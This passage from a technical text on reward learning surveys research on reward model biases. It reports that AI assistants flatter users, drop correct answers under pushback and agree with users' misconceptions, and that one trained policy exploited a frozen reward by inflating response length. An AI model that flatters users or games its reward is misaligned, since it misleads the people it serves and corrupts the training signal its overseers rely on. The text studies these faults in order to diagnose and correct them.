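A neural discriminator can use any pattern in the text, and it is hard to find out which ones it relies on. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) used their method, PARED, to restrict the discriminator to eight features that a developer can name. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model, Gemma 3 27B, assigns on a scale from 1 to 10. Five measure how much of the response belongs to each of five topics, found by a standard statistical method. The last is the response's length in tokens.

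The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products. It can do no better than chance once the policy matches the demonstrations on the averages of all these quantities. The method therefore resembles Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, which matched an expert's feature totals. The reward can't capture anything the eight features leave out. None of them measures whether a medical claim is true, except to the extent that Gemma's helpfulness score reflects it.

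Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 rather than people wrote all the demonstrations. It answered each of 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child, with different instructions for each audience, which produced 4,000 responses. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. Each audience had its own discriminator, and PARED refitted both during training, giving half the weight to the policy's recent responses and the matching demonstrations. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak ($\eta = 100$).

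Wiliński and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each trained model's responses with those of the original Qwen model on 400 new prompts per audience. Each pair went to the judge in both orders, and they dropped the pairs where its verdict changed with the order. The trained models won this often:

| Training method | Starting from the original model | Starting from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
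| SFT | 79.0% | – |
| DPO, with demonstrations as the preferred responses | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on Gemma's two scores alone | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED after SFT won 85.8% of the time against the original model, and SFT alone won 79.0%. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, although these win rates don't come from a direct comparison of the two. PARED's advantage over DPO is less certain because their intervals overlap. Maximising Gemma's two scores after SFT produced a worse model than SFT alone, so the demonstrations seem to have supplied something the scores lacked, perhaps how much of each quality to aim for.

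However, PARED raised the SFT model's win rate while moving it further from the demonstrations on the eight features, which it had already matched well, so the gain did not come from closer imitation. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may reflect the judge's preferences in style or length. The method also did less well with a different policy, Gemma 3 4B. PARED after SFT won 61.8% of the time, compared with 50.1% for SFT alone and 75.9% for training on the two scores.

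Another test shows how much even a discriminator with only eight features depends on which model wrote the text. It measured how often the discriminator scored a random demonstration above a random other response, where 50% is chance. The discriminator did so about 87% of the time when GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations and GPT-OSS-20B wrote the other responses, but 68% of the time when GPT-5.1 wrote both and only the instructions differed. Much of what separated the demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's responses was therefore GPT-5.1's style rather than what the instructions asked for.

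The named features were most useful when something went wrong. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminators once, froze them, and trained the SFT model against the resulting reward. Average response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the GPT-5.1 demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored the policy's responses above real demonstrations 92% of the time.

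The coefficients explain why. For adults, the discriminator gave length a weight of +2.57 and its square a weight of +2.75, with length measured in units of 2,048 tokens. Ignoring interactions between length and other features, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the log-odds that the response is a demonstration, which multiplies the odds by roughly ten. The SFT model's responses were initially so similar to the demonstrations that the discriminator could barely separate them, so these weights may have captured little more than chance differences. Sun and van der Schaar expected trouble in this situation.

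Refitting the discriminator during training prevented the runaway. Once the policy typically wrote long responses, length no longer indicated that a response came from GPT-5.1, and the average length settled at about 648 tokens. The model trained this way beat the original 85.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the model trained on the frozen reward. When the researchers removed length from the features instead, refitting made almost no difference (84.6% against 83.7%), so a developer who had known which feature to drop could have frozen the reward safely. The frozen reward also didn't cause this damage when training started from the original model. Refitting fixed this fault, but a policy could still exploit other faults that the eight features don't reveal.

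### What the starting model contributes

Using comparisons instead of demonstrations avoids the problem of authorship, because both responses usually come from the same model, but pretraining still influences the reward model. Apart from its new output layer, the reward model starts with everything the language model learned about words and how they go together.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this affects the scores of ten leading open reward models from RewardBench. Six were built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. The study builds on exhaustive token search, which gives a reward model a question and records its score for every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward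 model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability". Another covers communion, or relationships with others, with words such as "family" and "friendship". For the main test, they scored only the listed words, which takes much less compute than scoring the whole vocabulary. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

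When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect something like values. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. They were also relative, since the ten highest-scoring tokens for Llama-based models still included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3). For Gemma-based models, the counts were 5 and 0.

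The results were less clear for a second set of word lists, which covered moral themes. As answers to a question about the best thing, words about authority and fairness ranked higher in Llama-based models, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher in Gemma-based models. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference went the same way when the question was about the worst thing, so the models may just favour those words regardless of the question.

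The differences were present before reward training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to these words as answers, and found the same split between agency and communion in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward, using the log-ratio from DPO. If $p$ is a token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama, $\log q - \log p$ is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, up to scale and a constant. A practical difficulty is that this ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write. A token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a million gets 13.8, more than any sensible answer. The researchers therefore multiplied the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

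$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p).$$

To check this measure, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The measure ranked all ten at the top. The fine-tuning used only 360 short examples, which shows how easily demonstrations can change what a model favours. When they compared the ordinary Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" ranked first out of about 85,000 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

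This evidence is observational, and developers of public reward models differ in their data and methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then held steady. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. More data left a smaller gap, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. The choice of dataset made little difference.

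In other cases the gap persisted. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and its difference from the Llama-based model did not shrink even with the largest amount of training data. Two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a training method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

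These experiments show that the starting model matters, but not which of its features matter. Llama and Gemma differ in size, vocabulary, training method and pretraining text, and Christian and colleagues did not vary these separately. Pretraining text is the most likely source of a preference for "Freedom" over "Love", but nobody has yet traced the preference to particular documents. It is also uncertain whether a reward model's scores for one-word answers predict its scores for whole paragraphs, though the earlier work found similar patterns in answers several tokens long.

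### Initialisation as a prior, and where the analogy fails

These results can be understood by treating the starting model as a Bayesian prior, an estimate of which rewards are plausible before any data arrive. Each comparison then shifts the estimate. Suppose the model's initial lean toward agreeing with the user counts as much as 100 comparisons in which agreement won 73 times and correction won 27, and real raters choose the correction 70% of the time. The estimated share for the correction is just under half after 100 real comparisons, 66% after 1,000, and almost exactly 70% after 10,000. For a pair of responses unlike any that raters have compared, the estimate stays at 27%.

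Much of what Christian and colleagues found fits this explanation. The gap was widest at the start and shrank as data accumulated. It also concerned questions that are probably rare in preference datasets, since users seldom ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever. The explanation also helps with the identifiability problem. Many rewards can fit the same comparisons equally well, so the starting weights may determine which of them training arrives at.

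The starting model differs from a prior because it is a single set of weights, not a probability distribution over rewards. Developers can't tell from those weights how many comparisons it would take to overcome a bias, so they can only find out by training. The starting model doesn't even define a reward, because the new output layer usually begins with random weights. The reward model inherits an internal representation of text in which some distinctions are easier to learn than others. A network that already separates warm words from ambitious ones can turn that distinction into a difference in score after very few comparisons.

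The influence of a prior also depends only on the prior and the data, while that of a starting model depends on training choices as well, such as the learning rate, the number of steps and any term that keeps the network close to where it began. In the run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing a third of the way through training. The models that kept their gap after 630,000 comparisons may have done so because of their training method. A Bayesian who trusted the prior less could widen it, but a developer has no equivalent setting for pretraining, and choosing another starting model brings different leanings.

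The language model's biases also enter RLHF through the base policy. The optimal policy is the base policy reweighted by the reward. The base policy and the reward model both usually come from pretrained models, so correcting the biases in one doesn't remove them from the other.

### Telling the sources apart

Suppose a reward model scores the agreement 0.85 points above the correction. To find out how much of this difference comes from pretraining, a developer can train a second reward model on the same comparisons from a different starting model, as Christian and colleagues did. If the difference shrinks or changes sign, the starting model accounts for some of it. If the difference stays the same, both starting models may still share a bias toward agreement, since developers train such models on large amounts of similar web text.

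Demonstrators can influence a reward model trained on comparisons in two ways. First, developers often start the reward model from the SFT model, which was trained on demonstrations, so it inherits what SFT taught. Second, SFT shapes the responses that raters see. If no demonstrator corrected a user, the SFT model may rarely do so, and raters will have few corrections to choose. Starting the reward model from a version without SFT would test the first influence, and collecting comparisons of more varied responses would test the second.

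The sources also influence each other. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues used summaries written by a model trained with RLHF as demonstrations, so a reward learned from them indirectly contains the preferences of earlier raters. A reward model that starts from an instruction-tuned model also inherits such preferences if the developers used human feedback to train that model.

The raters' contribution is the easiest to check because the comparison data records their choices. A developer can count how often raters chose the agreeing response over the correcting one without training any model. If raters split evenly but the reward model still scores the agreeing response 0.85 higher, the gap comes from the starting model or from what the reward model generalised from other prompts. If 70% of raters chose the agreeing response, the reward model has learned to reproduce their choices.

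## Agreement with the user in preference data and reward models

Before anyone had checked the comparisons, researchers suspected that raters reward agreement. In a 2021 blog post, Ajeya Cotra warned that training on human judgements could produce models whose answers appeal to evaluators but are wrong. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) then found sycophancy in language models in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. In some of their multiple-choice tests, users introduced themselves as holding a certain view, for example on politics or philosophy, and larger models more often chose the answer the user would prefer. They also suspected flaws in human preferences, but a finished model's behaviour doesn't show what its raters chose.

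### What raters preferred in Anthropic's data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often gave up correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user named the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the mistake in their analysis of the poem, although they could name the right poet when asked.

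Developers had used human feedback to train all five assistants, so Sharma and colleagues turned to the comparisons themselves. They sampled 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset in which Siththaranjan and colleagues had looked for hidden context. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression:

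$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if the first response has more of feature $i$, −1 if the second has more, and 0 if they are about equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature affects raters' choices, and a prior keeps it near zero unless the data support a larger value. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that is a weighted sum of named features, much like the reward Abbeel and Ng assumed for driving.

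The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. The named features therefore predict raters' choices almost as well as a large network does, though the network may rely on other patterns.

Sharma and colleagues found that no single feature changed the probability of a rater choosing a response by more than about 6 percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, even when they left out a sixth of the data or removed another feature, though an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive. Raters also favoured truthful responses, all else being equal.

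The regression adds up the features, so it gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. A positive weight could therefore come from raters who always like agreement or from raters who like it only when the user is right.

### Choosing responses with a reward model

Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Its training data included human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They sampled up to 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and kept the highest-scoring one. For comparison, they made a less sycophantic scorer by prefacing each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees.

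The ordinary reward model consistently selected more sycophantic responses than the modified one. Still, when the ordinary model chose from more responses, the assistant became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But when Anthropic trained Claude 2 against the ordinary reward model, biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes increased during reinforcement learning. In an older 52-billion-parameter model trained against another reward model, biased feedback and biased answers increased, but repetition of users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

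Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to it. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have removed it during training, but the sycophancy remained. Whether raters lean towards sycophantic answers is a separate question from how optimisation can amplify a small leaning.

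They also tested false beliefs directly, with 266 misconceptions such as the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. They ranked these by difficulty, using Claude 2's estimate of the probability that each was true. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive response that agreed with the user. An earlier reward model had scored the persuasive response highest of 4,096 attempts.

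Claude 2's reward model scored persuasive agreement with a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates the effect of agreement, because the bare correction gave no details and had not been selected for its score. The reward model usually scored the agreement below a correction that included an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher 45% of the time.

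Crowd workers also compared the persuasive agreement with the explained correction, and five people judged each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, so they had little reason to feel flattered. They also had no internet access. They most likely erred because they could not tell which response was true.

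The reward model's errors also limited how much selecting among responses could reduce sycophancy. When the researchers sampled 4,096 responses from a model prompted to be sycophantic, the response the reward model scored highest still agreed with about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. Selecting with a perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%, so the samples often included a truthful response that the reward model did not score highest.

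### Flattery in personal advice

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels and personal decisions that have no answer to look up. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) call excessive affirmation in such cases social sycophancy. They base the definition on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image that a person wants to maintain with others. A response can preserve face by validating the user's feelings and perspective, avoiding clear guidance, or accepting the user's framing of the problem.

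They used GPT-4o to detect these behaviours in preferred and dispreferred responses. One sample contained 1,445 advice queries from three preference datasets, and the other contained 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF:

| Behaviour | Advice queries: preferred | Advice queries: dispreferred | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoids clear guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
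| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

Preferred responses differed from dispreferred ones in validation and indirectness by small but statistically significant amounts. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing, as a response does when it drafts a polite request for antibiotics. Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 widely used models validated users in 72% of responses to general advice queries, compared with 22% of human responses. A 5-point difference in the preference comparisons cannot account for this 50-point gap unless optimisation enlarges it or something else in training contributes.

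Experiments with users give more direct evidence that people like being told they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two such experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post about a dispute. Reddit users had judged the author to be in the wrong, and participants read an AI response that either sided with the author or agreed with Reddit. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to either affirm or condemn what they had done.

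In both experiments, participants rated the affirming responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming model more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. But affirmation left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Their willingness to repair the relationship was 28% lower in the first experiment and 10% lower in the second.

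Participants didn't necessarily recognise the affirmation as flattery. They used words such as "objective" and "fair" for the affirming model about as often as other participants used them for the critical one. A rater who mistakes affirmation for objectivity could choose the sycophantic response while trying to reward honest advice.

In the second experiment, the researchers told the critical model to treat the user's actions as unjustified whatever the user had done, so some participants may have been reacting to undeserved blame rather than to the absence of flattery. The first experiment avoids most of this problem because its critical responses followed the Reddit verdict. The journal version of the paper, published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and again finds that people trusted and preferred sycophantic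 models.

However, people do not always reward sycophancy. In an experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) found that people exposed to factual sycophancy relied on the model only 58% of the time and reported less trust in it afterwards. Perhaps users can spot a factual error more easily than one-sided advice about a quarrel.

### Whether the user is right

If a user says that antibiotics don't act on viruses, a response that agrees is accurate, and a rater who prefers it isn't rewarding flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues therefore define sycophancy in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) as inappropriate agreement, which means validating the user when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. To measure it, they had to judge the user's claims as well as the responses.

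Their grader is a language model that first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable. It also records how open the user seems to criticism, and how much harm wrongly agreeing or wrongly disagreeing could do. It then rates the response's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. Fixed rules combine the claim's label with the type of response to determine whether the response inappropriately agreed or pushed back.

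The claim in the antibiotics prompt is invalid. The response that corrects it is a strong challenge and scores 0. The response that agrees drafts the request as if the claim were true, so it probably counts as implicit validation, which scores 5, and the grader should flag it. If the user had been right, the same strong challenge would have counted as inappropriate pushback.

Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses themselves, discussed the cases where they differed, and compared the majority label with the grader's. The grader matched the majority on 92% of responses. In all 24 mismatches, the grader found inappropriate agreement and the majority didn't, so the grader's absolute rates are probably too high. On a separate set of 99 examples with expert labels, it matched the expert label on 93%.

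Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users enter their own prompts and vote between two responses, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four responses, which the researchers split into pairs. They kept only conversations in which the user made at least one claim.

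The gap in the next table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable:

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

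Part of the difference between datasets comes from ties. Among pairs that differed in agreeability, raters chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. If nothing else affected their choices, these shares would correspond to reward differences of about 0.36 and 0.10.

Unlike the regression of Sharma and colleagues, though, these gaps don't adjust for other things that affect raters' choices. In Chatbot Arena, for example, a stronger model that is also more agreeable would produce a positive gap even if voters ignored agreement.

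The gaps also depend on what the user has claimed:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |

For valid factual claims, raters in all three datasets favoured the more agreeable response, as they should. The datasets differ most on invalid moral claims, where voters in Chatbot Arena strongly preferred the more agreeable response and annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Some of these results may be based on as few as 100 comparisons, the researchers' threshold. If half of those were ties, the margin of error would be about 13 points. For invalid moral claims, the preference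 for agreement in Chatbot Arena would still be clear, but the gaps in the other two datasets could be zero.

Raters also generally had a stronger preference for agreement when users seemed closed to criticism. When a Chatbot Arena user made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable response (a gap of −3.5%), possibly because people who ask for criticism really want it.

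Community Alignment's low gaps are harder to explain. The gap was +0.7% in its English subset, so language isn't the reason. Its annotators don't always resist false claims either, since the gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1% among those in the United States, though this came from only 375 pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may approach the task with values in mind, while Chatbot Arena voters may just pick the response they like. Three of these researchers also helped create Community Alignment, so an independent replication would be useful.

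Two other language models graded many of the same pairs, and every overall gap stayed positive. But any two graders gave the same verdict, whether that one response was more agreeable or that both were equal, only 54–61% of the time. Random grading errors would pull the measured gaps toward zero, so the true gaps may be larger. Errors shared by all the graders could bias the measured gaps in either direction.

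### Two explanations for the same comparisons

Raters may reward flattery, preferring agreement whether or not the user is right. Or they may reward agreement mostly when it is warranted, and the reward model may generalise that preference to cases where it isn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the second possibility for datasets with many valid claims.

The two explanations can produce the same overall preference. Suppose users are right in 80% of the comparisons, and that each comparison is between a response that agrees and one that disagrees:

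| What raters reward | Choose agreement when the user is right | Choose agreement when the user is wrong | Choose agreement overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Mostly warranted agreement | 80% | 40% | 72% |

A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will score agreement 0.94 higher in both cases, since that is the log-odds of 72%. It will predict that 72% of raters prefer the agreement on the antibiotics prompt, even if 60% of them prefer the correction. The truth of the claim then acts like hidden context, because it affects the raters' choices but the reward model can't use it.

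A reward model that recognises false claims would do better. With the warranted-agreement raters, it would score agreement 1.4 higher when the user is right and 0.4 lower when the user is wrong. Reward models start from language models that contain a fair amount of medical knowledge, so they can probably recognise the mistake about antibiotics. They should have more trouble with false claims that sound plausible. Sharma and colleagues' results fit this, since the reward model they tested did worst on the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. But their crowd workers also did worse on harder misconceptions, so the reward model may have learned the raters' mistakes as well as making its own.

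Some of the evidence suggests that raters favour agreement when it is warranted. Sharma and colleagues found that raters also valued truthfulness. In HH-RLHF, the gap was much smaller for invalid moral claims than for contested ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that when only one of two responses in Chatbot Arena pushed back inappropriately, voters chose it 26% of the time. Some of the overall preference for agreeable responses therefore comes from raters rejecting responses that wrongly contradict the user.

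The results for inappropriate agreement are less reassuring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the gaps as slight, at +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. But these gaps are calculated over all pairs, including the more than 80% in which both responses or neither agreed inappropriately, which cannot show a preference. In the remaining pairs, raters chose the inappropriately agreeing response 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and about 50% in Community Alignment. If raters had consistently rewarded only warranted agreement, they would have chosen it much less than half the time, unless those responses were better in other ways.

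So these data don't show that people generally prefer flattery, but raters don't reliably penalise it either. A reward model needs such penalties to learn that agreeing with a false claim is worse than correcting it. The best evidence that people actually prefer flattery comes from moral and personal questions, where Chatbot Arena voters judged responses to their own prompts and participants in the second experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues judged advice about their own conflicts.

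Raters may also want to reward agreement only when it is warranted but fail to notice that a claim is false, as Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers probably did. Their choices would look the same as those of people who enjoy flattery. The difference matters when correcting the data, because access to reliable sources would help a mistaken rater but not one who likes being agreed with.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

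The most direct test would compare a reward model with its own raters on new prompts where the user is wrong. Suppose the raters choose the response that agrees with the user on 40% of these prompts, but the reward model favours it on 72%. The excess must come from the reward model, either from how it generalised or from the model it was trained from. If both figures are 72%, the reward model has reproduced the raters' choices accurately, and the problem comes from those choices.

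Another test would be to train a reward model only on comparisons in which the user was right. If the model then scored agreeing with a user's false claim above correcting it, this would show that training on warranted agreement can lead a reward model to favour unwarranted agreement. Repeating the experiment with reward models built from several different language models would help rule out a preference inherited from pretraining. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded existing comparisons but did not train models on them, so their study can't show how a reward model would generalise.

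Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures correction selectivity, which is whether an assistant accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. This measure would suit both tests. The benchmark tests assistants, but a researcher could apply the same idea to reward models by checking whether the score for agreement falls when the user's claim changes from true to false. A low score for agreement with false claims wouldn't be enough by itself, since a reward model that penalised all agreement would also give one.

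To separate raters who like flattery from raters who make mistakes, researchers could give some of them the relevant facts before they choose. If informed raters still preferred the response that agreed about antibiotics, ignorance couldn't explain their preference. Researchers could also ask some people to judge responses to their own claims and ask others to judge the same responses. If both groups knew the facts and the people who made the claims preferred agreement more strongly, that would suggest that they like flattery.

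The behaviour of a finished assistant is weaker evidence, because agreement can also come from the context it receives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training or changes to any reward model. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

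## Length, confidence and persuasiveness in the learned reward

Besides agreement, a learned reward can favour other surface qualities, such as length and confidence. Suppose two answers to the antibiotics prompt say the same thing, and the reward model scores the longer, more confident one higher. Raters may like length and confidence, in which case the score reflects something they value. They may care only about accuracy but miss the errors in confident answers, in which case the score reflects a false belief. Or they may only slightly prefer such answers, and the reward model has wrongly exaggerated that preference. More comparisons from the same raters could reduce the reward model's error, but they would only measure the raters' values or false beliefs more precisely.

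### Length in the labels and in the scores

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, compared how often the longer response won in three preference datasets with how closely reward models trained on them tracked length:

| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Correlation between reward and length |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human comparisons) | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack (upvotes on technical answers) | 59.6% | 0.55 |
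| RLCD (responses a model wrote to be good or bad) | 63.1% | 0.67 |

Researchers measured the correlation between length and reward among eight responses to the same prompt. On WebGPT, the dataset whose labels favored longer responses the least, length accounted for about half of the variation in reward.

The reward model's scores could mostly track length even if it didn't give length too many points. A 55.7% preference for the longer response corresponds to a difference of only 0.23 points, but that difference would dominate the scores if the model learned little else. Singhal and colleagues found signs of this in training. The two scores were close for most pairs. In most pairs with a large difference, the longer response was the preferred one, and when the model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer response higher.

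They also tried removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On WebGPT this eliminated the positive correlation, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. In another test, they trained a policy on a reward that depended on nothing but length. Simulated judges preferred its WebGPT answers to the supervised model's 56% of the time, against 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. (The judges were language models, which may favour length themselves.)

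Some newer reward models have the opposite fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, picked it less often when it was padded, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. But on a broad benchmark, one of these recent models still tended to give longer responses higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Longer responses often contain more information, so this correlation doesn't show how much length itself affects the score.

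### Pairs that differ in one quality

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated five qualities: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness, which means touching on many points without saying anything specific. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to have more of one quality, then rewrite the result to have less of it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They made 100 pairs for each quality, and three people judged each pair. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four of the qualities, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions were about their own field, language processing.

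They tested four reward models of different sizes, built on Gemma and Llama and trained on the same public preference dataset. Averaged over the five qualities, the models' rankings differed from the majority human preference on 39.4% of pairs, but the results varied greatly between qualities.

People like lists, and the reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people chose it. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one of the two responses was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. Lambert considers style the most compelling way to understand what RLHF changes in a model, and on that view a reward for lists is partly a success. If we read RLHF as IRL, the reward model has learned something people value. A developer who thinks they value it too much is disagreeing with the raters.

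The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. People's dislike of the longer version is unsurprising, because the rewriting was designed to add words without adding information. The gap for jargon was similar, at 47.5% for the reward models and 20.9% for people. The reward models didn't prefer jargon, but they had failed to learn that people dislike it. In the training sample, the response with jargon had won 54.4% of the time, perhaps because people who use technical terms often know more. The raters may have been rewarding that knowledge, much as they may reward agreement because the user is often right.

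Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how strongly having more of a quality, such as length or vagueness, correlated with a response being chosen. The correlation averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. They describe the qualities as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices, but the signs differ, so on average the models favored qualities that people disfavored. For length and vagueness, the correlation with people's choices was about the same in the training sample as in the controlled pairs. The training labels therefore don't explain the models' preference in any simple way, which points to an error in what the models learned or to something from pretraining.

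People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate. Language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, so replacing human raters with an AI judge could add a bias that the humans didn't have.

### Training examples that count against a quality

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted quality. GPT-4o rewrote the losing response to add it, and the original winner remained the winner. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per quality, in two cases including some ordinary comparisons. The changes, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

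| Quality | How often reward models favoured it | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Agreement | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked, but it lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9%.

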